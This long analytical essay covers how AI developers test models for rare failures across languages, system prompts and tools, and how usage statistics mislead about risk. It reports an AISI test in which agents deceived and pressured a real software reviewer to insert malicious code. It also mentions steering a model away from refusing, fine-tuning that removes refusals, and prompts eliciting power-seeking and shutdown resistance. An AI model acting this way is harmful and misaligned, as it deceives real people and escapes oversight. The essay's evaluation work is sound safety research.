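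Fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model, can remove refusals almost completely when that is the aim. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber answers most of the advanced security requests that the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol refuses. A shared name or origin is therefore not enough reason to apply one model's safety results to another. We can't infer from this example, though, what happens when a phone company fine-tunes a model on old billing conversations.

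### The UK institute's runs on the live internet

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested agents in a configuration deliberately more permissive than a public product. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran seven models a total of 122 times on simulated computer networks. The agents had access to the real internet, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI wanted to find out the most the models could do.

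In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the person who reviewed changes, who refused. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. The institute has found no evidence of real-world harm.

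Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, so the runs show that these models can choose to deceive on their own while pursuing a difficult goal. This is important evidence about the models and about organisations that give them similar freedom, including AI developers and testers.

Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), but this isn't a reliable estimate of how often a released product would do so. Most of the actions belonged to one connected series of events, and some agents reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind, so the runs weren't independent. In several runs, AISI had also set up the task incorrectly, which led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the rules. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behaviour, because some agents did the same when they had correct instructions.

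AISI reports no matching runs with the filters on, so we can't tell whether the filters would have stopped these actions. They are meant to prevent misuse by people, and might have missed an agent that broke the rules without being asked. Internet access is normal for many coding agents, so only part of the configuration was unusual.

Better instructions might have made a large difference. AISI hadn't told the agents not to use the internet or deceive people. In its simulated tests of GPT-6 Astra, ruling out internet use more explicitly nearly eliminated malicious actions outside the exercise. Mythos 5 is a different model, though, and might not respond as strongly.

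Testers could learn more about released products by repeating the July tasks with simulated internet access and changing one condition at a time: the filters, the instructions or whether the task is possible. If the filters alone stopped nearly all the unauthorised actions, the July results would mainly apply to internal and trusted-access use. If the filters didn't, developers would have good reason to worry about any product that gives the same model a browser and a difficult task.

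## What tests can say about untested configurations

A developer has to judge how far its clean results apply to wrappers and languages it didn't test. Suppose it tests a model in English and Swahili and sees no failures. The model might still fail in those languages, but too rarely for the tests to catch. It might fail in Amharic, which the developer knows people use. Or it might fail in a setting nobody at the company has imagined, such as a game in which copies of the model bargain with each other in an invented language.

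Rare failures in a tested configuration are a different problem from configurations that were never tested. A developer can find rare failures in English by running more English tests, but those tests don't cover Amharic, however many it runs. The developer can add tests in Amharic, but it can't plan tests for a setting it hasn't thought of.

### The rule of three

If a model fails in a share $p$ of conversations, the chance that $n$ independent tests all come out clean is $(1-p)^n$. A tester who has seen no failures can ask how large $p$ could be before a clean run became unlikely. If "unlikely" means a chance of 5%, then

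$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 clean tests, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%.

The bound means that if the true failure rate were above 0.3%, all 1,000 tests would be clean less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.3%, because that probability would depend on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand. Nor is the bound an estimate of the true rate, since a perfect model would also produce 1,000 clean tests.

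In practice the bound is often too optimistic. If a tester makes 1,000 prompts by changing the names in 20 templates, the tests aren't independent, and they may be little more informative than 20 tests. If the judge detects only half of the failures, the bound doubles to $6/n$.

The bound is looser still when testers don't know what they are looking for. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* calculates a bound for its search for new kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's real traffic. It assumes that an automated audit would notice any new behaviour that appeared at least 10 times in about 700,000 replies, and that there were at most 10 new behaviours to find. On those assumptions, the audit had at least a 95% chance of catching every new behaviour with a rate of 0.00286% or more. For one known behaviour with a reliable judge, the rule of three gives a bound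 of about 0.0004%, roughly a seventh of that.

### A language with 0.1% of the traffic

If a developer runs 300,000 traffic-weighted conversations and sees no failures, the bound on the overall failure rate is 3/300,000, or 0.001%. But a language with 0.1% of the traffic accounts for only about 300 of those conversations, so the bound for that language is 3/300, or 1%.

The two bounds are consistent. If the model failed in 1% of conversations in the rare language and never in any other, the overall failure rate would be 0.1% of 1%, or 0.001%. So a very low overall failure rate can't rule out a rate a thousand times higher in one language.

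The developer could instead move 30,000 of its tests to the rare language:

| | Traffic-weighted | After moving 30,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in the rare language | 300 | 30,300 |
| Bound for the rare language | 1% | 0.01% |
| Tests in everything else | 299,700 | 269,700 |
| Bound for everything else | 0.0010% | 0.0011% |

If neither part shows any failures, the bound for the rare language is about 100 times tighter, and the bound for everything else is only about a tenth looser. The bound depends on $1/n$, so taking a tenth of the tests from a large sample loosens its bound only slightly. For deliberate misuse, the bound for the rare language is the one that matters, because an attacker can choose the language.

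A developer can't make the same exchange for every rare language, because ten languages with 30,000 tests each would use up the whole budget. The developer could instead give 3,000 tests to each of 50 languages. The bound for each language would then be 0.1%, and the bound for everything else would double to 0.002%.

If the model failed 0.1% of the time in all 50 languages, though, two or three of them would probably still, by chance, show no failures in testing. To have 95% confidence that all 50 bounds hold, the developer has to use about $6.9/n$ instead of $3/n$, which raises each bound to 0.23%.

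### Reweighting and its limit

Moving tests to a rare language is an example of stratified sampling, in which testers divide the traffic into groups and decide how many tests each group gets. To get the failure rate that users will encounter, they estimate the rate in each group separately and weight it by the group's share of traffic:

$$\hat F = \sum_i w_i\,\frac{k_i}{n_i},$$

where $w_i$ is the share of traffic, as before, $n_i$ is the number of tests in the group and $k_i$ is the number of failures.

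Suppose 30,000 tests in the rare language produce 60 failures and 270,000 tests elsewhere produce 27. The raw failure rate is 87 out of 300,000, or 0.029%. If the rare language makes up 0.1% of real traffic, the reweighted rate is 0.1% × 0.2% + 99.9% × 0.01%, or about 0.010%. The raw rate is nearly three times as high because the rare language made up 10% of the tests.

If nobody sampled a configuration, its number of tests $n_i$ and number of failures $k_i$ are both zero, so its estimated failure rate $k_i/n_i$ is undefined. Even if the developer knows the configuration's exact share of traffic, there is no estimated failure rate to multiply it by. Dropping the configuration and rescaling the other weights assumes that the model fails there as often as it does on average elsewhere.

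Without that assumption, a small untested share of traffic could account for most failures. If untested configurations make up 2% of traffic, and the failure rate in the rest is 0.01%, the overall rate could be anywhere from about 0.01% to about 2.01%. More tests of the other 98% would hardly narrow the range. OpenAI's main simulation, which left out API traffic, had this limitation.

A developer can learn something about configurations it never tests if it has a list of them and picks from the list at random. Suppose it draws 300 of its deployers' system prompts this way and tests each one thoroughly enough to recognise a bad one. If none of the 300 is bad, the developer can apply the rule of three to the prompts and conclude, with 95% confidence, that no more than about 1% of the prompts on the list are bad, including those it didn't test.

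Suppose a developer tests a random sample of 300 system prompts, and counts a prompt as bad if it makes the model fail in more than 1% of conversations. Each prompt then needs about 300 conversations without a failure, or 90,000 in all. Even if every sampled prompt passes, 1% of the full list could still be bad. On a list of 50,000, that is 500 prompts, and the developer wouldn't know which ones. The sample also has to be random, because testing the prompts of the 300 biggest customers wouldn't support any conclusion about those of the small ones.

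Even if Anthropic had picked its seven languages at random and the model was safe in all of them, the exact formula would still allow for up to 35% of the remaining languages to be unsafe. A stronger conclusion would need evidence that the model behaves similarly across languages.

### Forecasting failures rarer than the sample

OpenAI doesn't expect Deployment Simulation to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and other sampling methods have similar limits. Testers could measure rarer behaviour by getting more information from each test. A model might refuse one request 999 times in 1,000 and another 999,999 times in a million, but a tester who sends each request once will probably see two refusals.

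Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this hidden difference to forecast failures that hadn't yet occurred. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a reply to it shows the behaviour in question:

$$p(x) = P(\text{a reply to query } x \text{ shows the behaviour}).$$

Testers can estimate it by sampling many replies to the same query. For a particular harmful sentence, they can also read the probability that the model assigns to it.

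The method then has three steps:

1. Turn each elicitation probability into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. Riskier queries get higher scores, and the double logarithm spreads out the tiny probabilities.
2. Take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line, $\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$, where $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries that score above $\psi$. The slope $a$ is negative because fewer queries have higher scores.
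3. Extend the line to a larger number of queries. Among $n$ queries, the riskiest should be around the top $1/n$, so setting $S = 1/n$ gives its score, and reversing step 1 gives its elicitation probability:

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}, \qquad p_n = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}.$$

(The paper prints $\log n - b$, but its previous line implies a plus sign.) Extreme value theory gives the reason to expect a straight line. The largest values in many kinds of data follow one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, for which the line is straight.

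In a hypothetical test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least 1 in a million, and the top 0.1% at least 1 in 10,000. On the fitted line, $-\log p$ shrinks by a third each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

| Queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest one |
|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (tested) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | About 1 in 460 |
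| 100,000 (forecast) | About 1 in 60 |

An ordinary test of the 1,000 queries, with one reply each, would almost certainly find no failures. But according to the forecast, wider use will include a query that often causes a failure.

To test the method, the researchers had a helpful-only Claude model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 questions on dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They forecast how likely several older Claude models were to give a specific harmful answer to the riskiest query. When they used 900 queries to forecast the result for the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The share fell to 72% across all the combinations of sample sizes they tried, which included tests with as few as 100 queries.

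A factor of ten is a wide margin, since the true rate could be 1 in 100 when the forecast is 1 in 1,000. Some forecasts were much further off, and the average error across all combinations, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones, because they give a developer false confidence. But the forecasts were too low only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a single curve to all the scores.

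The probability of one exact sentence is also a poor substitute for the probability of any harmful answer. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 replies to most queries and counted the replies that contained a key term. Their forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, but extended to at most 10,000 queries.

### The same-distribution assumption

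Another of their experiments is closer to the problem of deployers' wrappers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in 21 fields, such as sales and medicine, with 15 different tones. The researchers forecast how likely the worst prompt was to make the model choose an answer in which it seeks power, resists being shut down or copies itself elsewhere. On questions where no tested prompt had made the bad answer the more likely one, the forecasts were off by an average of 14 percentage points, compared with 18 for the simpler method.

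This is some evidence that a developer can learn about untested prompts from tested ones. But one model wrote all of these prompts from one set of instructions, and the questions were multiple choice. The result may not hold for prompts from a different source, such as a phone company's ten pages of policy, used with Swahili-speaking customers and a refund tool.

The forecasts depend on test queries and deployment queries coming from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues state this assumption but did not study what happens when it is false. They note that attackers adapt their queries to the model and that people may use models in new settings.

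Suppose a developer tests 900 English queries and forecasts that the riskiest of 90,000 will get the model to comply 1 time in 1,000. Suppose also that a deployer then launches a product in Amharic, where the model complies with 30% of harmful requests. Even accurate English scores might not reveal this, because the forecast applies only to queries like those in the test.

Forecasts can go wrong in this way even if the developer samples its test queries from traffic that includes the rare language. If that language makes up 0.1% of queries, a random test of 900 queries has a 41% chance of including none in it, while a deployment of 90,000 queries will include about 90. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test set may be too small to capture the most extreme queries. A developer could reduce the problem by forecasting separately for each language, but it would need test queries in every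 language.

### Sampling from an unsafe copy

Estimating a very small elicitation probability normally takes a huge number of replies. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number through importance sampling, which here means sampling from a deliberately unsafe copy of the model and correcting for the difference between the copy and the original.

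The researchers made the unsafe copy by adding a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal representation of the text, which pushed it away from refusing. They then gave each harmful reply a weight according to how likely the original model was to write it:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{P(x_j)}{U(x_j)}\,h(x_j),$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_k$ are replies from the unsafe copy, $P$ and $U$ are the probabilities that the original and the copy give to each reply, and $h$ is 1 if a judge considers the reply harmful and 0 otherwise.

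Suppose the original model writes a harmful reply 1 time in 10,000 and the unsafe copy does so 1 time in 5. In 500 replies, the original would probably produce no harmful ones, but the copy would produce about 100. In the simplest case, each of those 100 replies is 2,000 times as likely to come from the copy as from the original, so each counts as 1/2,000 of a failure. Together they count as 0.05 failures in 500 replies, which matches the original model's rate of 1 in 10,000.

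On five open-weight models, Angell and colleagues generally matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies. They could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies.

They also showed that a model that responds safely to a request once may still respond harmfully on another attempt. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely reply to each of 313 harmful requests, it failed on 1.6% of them. After 10,000 replies to each request, it had given at least one harmful reply to 74.0%. Errors by the judge could account for some of this increase. If a judge wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 safe replies, about 63% of requests would get at least one false alarm in 10,000 attempts. The researchers acknowledge that such errors can affect their estimates.

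The method works only if the unsafe copy has some chance of writing every harmful reply that the original could write. A reply the copy could never write would not appear in any sample, so there would be nothing to weight. Angell and colleagues solve this by mixing some of the original model's probabilities into the copy's. A tester has no equivalent solution for an untested configuration, because that configuration has zero chance of appearing in the sample. Reweighting therefore fails for the same reason it failed with stratified sampling.

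Each estimate also applies only to the exact wording of one request. When another model reworded the requests without trying to trick the target, some probabilities rose enormously. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's probability of a harmful reply rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% with the riskiest of 25 rewordings. The lower figure is hard to verify, because 10,000 ordinary replies without a failure would show only that the rate was below 0.03%. The increase is still large enough to matter. If ordinary rewording can change the risk this much, a new language or system prompt might too.

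Angell and colleagues used their estimates to predict the worst risk among held-back requests, and the predictions were good. But the held-back and tested requests were rewordings of the same 309 originals, and the researchers seem to have split them at random. If so, nearly every held-back request would have had a similar request in the test, making its risk much easier to predict than the risk in a new configuration.

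This method requires access to the weights, so only the developer could use it on a closed model. The experiments covered small models that didn't reason before answering, and each test was a single message. Nobody has yet shown comparable savings for long conversations or agents.

### Why testing can't show very low failure rates

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examined this problem for programs that control aircraft and nuclear reactors. A typical requirement was at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. A program that just met it would fail about once in 10 billion hours, so testers would need an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

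For language models, the rule of three gives a simple version of this argument. To show that a model will probably fail less than once in its next $N$ uses, evaluators have to show that its failure rate is below $1/N$, which takes about $3N$ tests with no failures. A product with 10 million conversations a day would need about 11 billion such tests to support this claim for one year. Strictly, the count restarts whenever the developer changes the model.

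Butler and Finelli accept one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process them quickly in a test. If a system gets one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, testing to their standard takes 16 days. This exception is useful for the untested tail. A small company's bot with 1,000 conversations a year needs only about 3,000 realistic tests without a failure to show that it will probably have less than one accidental failure a year. Someone still has to judge the results, and Butler and Finelli point out that this can take much longer than running the program.

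If a model fails once in 10,000 requests and its filter misses 1 in 10,000 unsafe outputs, multiplying the two rates gives a combined failure rate of 1 in 100 million. This assumes that the filter is at least as good at catching the model's actual failures as it is at catching other unsafe text. To confirm that it misses at most 1 in 10,000 of those failures, the developer would need about 30,000 of them. Collecting that many would take about 300 million requests, the same number needed to test the model and filter together.

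Engineers tried a similar shortcut by having separate teams write versions of a program and letting the versions vote on the output. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which 27 versions ran on a million inputs and failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were unrelated. They also warn that testers could easily miss such a connection. If two versions failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it, and the testers might wrongly conclude that the system was about a thousand times safer than it was.

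Other specialists differ mainly on how often reliability is still worth measuring. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, agrees that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that measuring reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in all. He adds that developers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk where measurement is possible.

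AI developers can use tests to support a claim such as "fewer than 1 rude reply in 100,000", but not a claim that a widely used model will never give decisive help with a weapon. The second claim needs evidence that doesn't depend on counting failures, such as evidence that the model lacks the knowledge even in its strongest configuration.

### Configurations nobody has thought of

A random sample of real traffic can include settings that no tester imagined. It can also be used to estimate the share of traffic whose settings don't appear in the sample. The Good–Turing estimate of this share is the number of settings that appear exactly once, divided by the size of the sample. If 100,000 conversations include 4,000 system prompts that each appear once, then about 4% of traffic uses prompts that aren't in the sample.

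That 4% is the untested configurations' share of the sample and doesn't measure how often they fail. It also applies only to the products and period sampled. xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic posts on a combination of old and current instructions that didn't exist until an update created it, so nobody could have sampled it from earlier traffic. Pairwise testing can find unexpected combinations, but only of settings that somebody has listed.

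Once a new configuration is in use, the developer can collect evidence about it. Jones and colleagues suggest running their forecasts on live traffic, where a rising elicitation probability could warn of a failure before it happens. Because the queries would come from the deployment itself, the forecast would depend less on old tests resembling new uses.

The rule of three applies to live traffic too. After 300 monitored conversations without a failure, the upper bound on a new configuration's failure rate is 1%, and after 3,000 it is 0.1%. A developer could withhold the riskier tools until the bound was low enough, provided that its monitoring would detect a failure and that an early failure wouldn't be catastrophic.

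## How user statistics can mislead about risk

Developers need to know how much people use each configuration so they can weight tests by traffic and decide what to monitor first. But usage is only one part of risk, and published user figures often measure usage poorly.

### Share of use and share of failures

Suppose that 95% of conversations happen in common configurations, where a model fails once in 100,000, and 5% happen in rare ones, where it fails once in 1,000. A million conversations would then give these results:

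| Configurations | Conversations | Failures | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 950,000 | 9.5 | 16% |
| Rare | 50,000 | 50 | 84% |

Halving the failure rate in the common configurations prevents about 5 failures, while halving it in the rare ones prevents 25.

This result depends on the hundredfold difference in failure rates. If the rare configurations have a share $w$ of use and fail $r$ times as often as the common ones, their share of all failures is

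$$\frac{wr}{wr + (1-w)}.$$

When $w$ is 5%, the rare configurations cause about 10% of failures if they fail twice as often, and more than half only if they fail over 19 times as often. Most gaps that researchers have measured between languages are far smaller than 19-fold. Gaps between tools can be larger. Prompt injection attacks on Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 succeeded about 120 times as often when the model was operating a computer as when it was coding. These attacks were deliberate, so their success rate doesn't measure how often accidents happen, but the gap suggests that a small share of use with a different tool deserves more suspicion than a small share in a different language.

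### Small percentages of a very large number

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, and The Decoder calculated that these percentages amounted to 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week.

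By late September 2026, ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to 新浪网's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). If OpenAI's percentages still hold, 1.8 million people show signs of suicidal planning each week and 840,000 show signs of psychosis or mania. A model that responded well to 99% of those 1.8 million people would still fail 18,000 of them every week.

OpenAI's figures estimate how many people show signs of distress, not how many come to harm. They are also easy to get wrong, since a classifier that mistakenly flagged just 0.1% of the other users would add about 1.2 million people to the total. OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases, and that its figures may change materially as its methods improve.

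The percentages are much smaller for messages than for people. OpenAI found explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts in 0.05% of messages and signs of psychosis or mania in 0.01%. A random sample of 10,000 messages would therefore contain about five of the first kind and one of the second. To collect 1,000 messages with signs of suicidal thoughts, a developer would have to draw about 2 million at random or search for them deliberately.

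### Attackers move when a developer fixes something

Records of past use are least helpful for predicting misuse, because attackers respond to what the developer does. Suppose people make 10,000 attempts a month to get forbidden help from a model. Nearly all the attempts use a common configuration, where 2% succeed, and a few use a rare one, where 20% succeed. The developer then improves the common configuration until only 0.1% of attempts succeed there.

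| | Attempts in the common configuration | Attempts in the rare configuration | Total successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fix | 9,900 | 100 | 218 |
| After the fix, nobody moves | 9,900 | 100 | 30 |
| After the fix, half move | 4,950 | 5,050 | 1,015 |

If half of the attempts move, attackers succeed nearly five times as often as before the fix. If only about 10% move, the fix has no net benefit.

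The attackers may have stayed in the common configuration because they didn't know about the rare one or didn't need it. Before the fix, an attacker in the common configuration needed about 50 attempts per success, and afterwards about 1,000, which is a good reason to try other configurations. Many would probably give up instead, but the developer can't tell how many will move from the 100 earlier attempts in the rare configuration.

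Studies of ordinary use can also leave out the people most likely to cause harm. OpenAI's public data on ChatGPT use excludes deleted conversations and messages from banned and deactivated accounts, according to its *Download data and methodology*. These exclusions make sense for studying how AI affects the economy, but they make the data a poor source on misuse.

Anthropic reports misuse separately, case by case. Anthropic's September report has 154 pages on operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Misuse Dossier And 2030 Economic Model* (2026). Testers can learn attackers' methods from these cases but can't calculate a rate of misuse, because the report covers only what Anthropic caught. One case was the surveillance of 25 million SIM cards. Their owners may never have used Claude, so a count of Claude's users would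 greatly understate how many people the misuse affected.

### Rankings that depend on the unit

A developer that wants to test "the biggest markets" or "the main languages" has to decide what to count. Here are four recent rankings:

| What the company counted | Top of the list |
|---|---|
| Total use of Claude.ai, November 2025 | US, India, Japan, UK, South Korea |
| Use of Claude relative to working-age population, June 2026 | Australia, Singapore, Switzerland, Luxembourg, New Zealand |
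| Main language of ChatGPT users, other than English, June 2026 | Spanish, Portuguese, Arabic |
| Growth in a language's share of ChatGPT users, July 2023 to June 2026 | Uzbek, Kazakh, Burmese |

The two lists of countries have no country in common. The list for total use comes from Anthropic. El Observador's *Uruguay lidera América Latina en uso per cápita de Claude* explains that the other list uses an index, which divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population. Australia scores 6.40, so its share of Claude use is 6.4 times its share of that population.

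India has 5.8% of Claude.ai use, according to Anthropic, but nearly a fifth of the world's working-age people, so it would score only about 0.3 on an index of use per working-age person. Yet India is ChatGPT's largest market outside the US, with more than 100 million weekly users (SMEStreet's *OpenAI Signals Report Highlights AI Use Trends In India*). For accidents, the total number of users matters more than the index, because far more people could encounter a fault in India than in Luxembourg, even though a person in Luxembourg may be more likely to use Claude.

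The language lists come from OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), which reports that over half of active users now write mainly in a language other than English. OpenAI gives each user one primary language, the one they use in the most messages, so someone who writes 60% of their messages in English and 40% in Swahili isn't counted under Swahili. The growth ranking also leaves out languages with fewer than 1 million active users. A language with 900,000 users wouldn't appear, even though a fault that affected 1% of them would reach 9,000 people.

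Account settings can be even less reliable. KEYT reports that most of the users Facebook's researchers interviewed in India had set their profiles to English, though it puts English literacy in the country at around 10%. A company that counted languages by profile setting would badly underestimate its need to test in Hindi or Bengali.

Counting messages creates a different problem, because the same job can take many messages in one product and few in another. In the June edition of its Economic Index, a regular study of how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) found that a typical conversation to produce a blog post took 13 rounds in its chat and office products. The typical session for the same task in Claude Code, its coding agent, had one human prompt. A count of human messages would make the chat products look 13 times as busy for equal work, even though the agent acts with less supervision.

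Usage statistics also depend on when the sample was taken. Anthropic found that personal conversations rose from about 35% of chat and office use on weekdays to nearly 50% at weekends, with more requests for emotional support and medical information. Tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. An earlier edition of Anthropic's report used conversations from 13 to 20 November 2025, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Ranks Among Top Claude Users But Anthropic Flags Widening AI Divide*. Tests drawn from those dates could easily miss a fault in tax advice.

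### What the usage studies leave out

OpenAI's newest data, *Signals individual data* (2026), cover messages sent on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans from July 2024 to September 2026. They exclude companies' accounts and Codex, so OpenAI warns that they probably underrepresent business and technical use. Those omissions matter a lot for safety because agents' mistakes can do serious harm. 新浪网 reports that ChatGPT Work and Codex together have over 35 million weekly users.

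OpenAI says it also excludes people who report being under 18 and people who opted out of letting the company train on their messages. It infers a user's country from their IP address, so the country can be wrong for anyone who uses a VPN.

The sample is also small for studying rare groups. In the guide to its first release of the data, OpenAI says it based each month's figures on 100,000 messages and added random noise to protect privacy. A language with 0.1% of messages would contribute about 100, and a sensitive topic that made up 1% of those would contribute about one. None of the 16 files in that release gave figures by language. The release ranked countries by messages per person but didn't give the totals, so readers couldn't use it to work out how many people a fault in one country might affect.

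Anthropic's study covers more kinds of product, including chat, the office assistant Cowork, Claude Code and API traffic that comes directly to Anthropic. It excludes API traffic that reaches Claude through another company's cloud service.

Even complete API records wouldn't show how many people use a model. The Kenyan phone company is one API customer, but its bot might serve millions of callers. A bank that uses the same model to sort invoices is also one customer, though only five employees may see the output. OpenAI reported that its API was processing more than 15 billion tokens (fragments of text) a minute when ChatGPT had just over 900 million weekly users, but we can't convert those tokens into a number of people without knowing what each customer does with them.

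When people run a model on their own computers, the developer has no record of its use. Download counts don't help much, because one copy might serve a single hobbyist or a whole hospital.

### Low use that follows from neglect

People are less likely to keep using a product that works badly in their language. If a chatbot writes clumsy Amharic, many Amharic speakers will give up or switch to English. They then no longer appear in the Amharic traffic, so weighting tests by traffic can leave the language with few tests and its faults unfixed.

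Usage figures alone can't show how often better models cause a language's use to grow. Use of Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese on ChatGPT may have grown quickly because newer models write them better, but cheaper plans and wider awareness could also explain the growth. Either way, a fast-growing language needs tests sooner than its current share alone would justify. If its share doubles every six months, 0.1% of traffic becomes 0.4% in a year.

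Facebook is the best-documented case of a technology company neglecting some of its users' languages. In 2020, 84% of its efforts against misinformation went to the United States and 16% to the rest of the world, according to an internal summary described by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021). The National Endowment for Democracy's *Digital Directions* (2021) cites a similar figure from The Atlantic. It reports that 90% of Facebook's users lived outside the United States, but those places received 13% of the staff hours that Facebook spent moderating misinformation. By those numbers, Facebook spent about 60 times as many of these hours per user in the United States as elsewhere.

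Some of the neglected languages were widely spoken. The Logic lists reports of inadequate moderation in Arabic, Bengali, Hindi and Urdu, as well as Amharic, Burmese, Dari, Oromo and Pashto. In The Core's *What Meta (formerly Facebook) Knew About India*, a source at the company says Facebook added a hate speech classifier for Hindi in 2018 and one for Bengali in 2020. Classifiers for violence and incitement in both languages followed only in early 2021. A company without a classifier for a language will detect less harm in it, so its records can make the language look safer than it is.

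Malay Mail (2021) describes long-standing concerns that hate speech on Facebook fuelled violence in developing countries, including the massacre of Rohingya people in Myanmar. Better moderation might not have prevented that violence, which also had political causes. Facebook responded to the reports by saying it was spending on technology to curb hate speech in many languages.

Facebook's history is strong evidence that a company can neglect most of its users and that serious harm can occur where it neglects them. It is weaker evidence that neglect reduces use, because people in India kept using Facebook in huge numbers. They may have had more reason to stay than a chatbot's users do, since their friends and relatives were also on Facebook.

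### Why use still matters for accidents

Facebook's case also supports using user statistics. If the company had allocated its moderators' hours in proportion to users, 90% of the hours would have gone to the countries that actually received 13%. Ignoring user statistics can therefore be much worse than following them too closely.

User statistics are the best starting point for ordinary accidents, because languages usually differ far more in traffic than in failure rates. Records of real use also stay useful for longer than one might expect. Sheahan and Carroll relied on the old WildChat conversations, yet 95% of their forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real failure rate, a small margin given that the rates differed by a factor of up to 10,000. Old chats are still a poor guide to agents.

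A developer can correct for some of the errors by combining each configuration's share of use with the number of tests it has had. Multiplying the rule-of-three bound, $3/n$, by the share of use gives a rough limit on how many failures the configuration could be causing unnoticed. Here is an example with invented figures:

| Configuration | Share of conversations | Tests without a failure | Possible failures per million conversations overall |
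|---|---|---|---|
| English chat | 90% | 100,000 | 27 |
| Coding agent | 2% | 1,000 | 60 |
| Swahili chat | 0.1% | 100 | 30 |

With 500 more tests and no failures, the limit for Swahili would fall from 30 to 5. The same number of tests in English would leave the English limit at about 27. If the developer had considered only use, it would have run nearly all 500 tests in English. The coding agent should also get more tests soon, because it has the highest limit and its failures are probably more severe. This calculation works only for accidents, not for attacks.

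### The figures a developer should publish

Outsiders can't do this calculation with the figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish now. To judge exposure, they would need:

- weekly users and conversations for each language, including small languages and people who use more than one
- separate figures for chat, agents and the API, with the number of actions that agents take as well as the number of human messages
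- an estimate of how many people API customers serve, and the share of traffic that comes through other companies' clouds
- the groups that the figures exclude, such as children and banned accounts, and how large they are
- the share of users and of messages that involve rare but serious risks, with the classifier's error rates in each language
- the number of safety tests in each language and product, next to its share of use

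A developer already has most of this information or could collect it. The number of people who use the model through the API is harder to find out, because the developer would have to ask its customers, and many of them could only guess. For languages with very few speakers, exact counts could put users' privacy at risk, so a range such as "10,000 to 50,000 weekly users" would be safer and still useful.

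Publishing the number of tests for each language and product has a more serious drawback, because attackers could look for those with the fewest. A developer could reduce this risk by publishing broad ranges and giving the exact numbers to a government safety institute. But attackers can already find weak configurations by trying them, while outside researchers have no easy way to learn which ones the developer has never tested.
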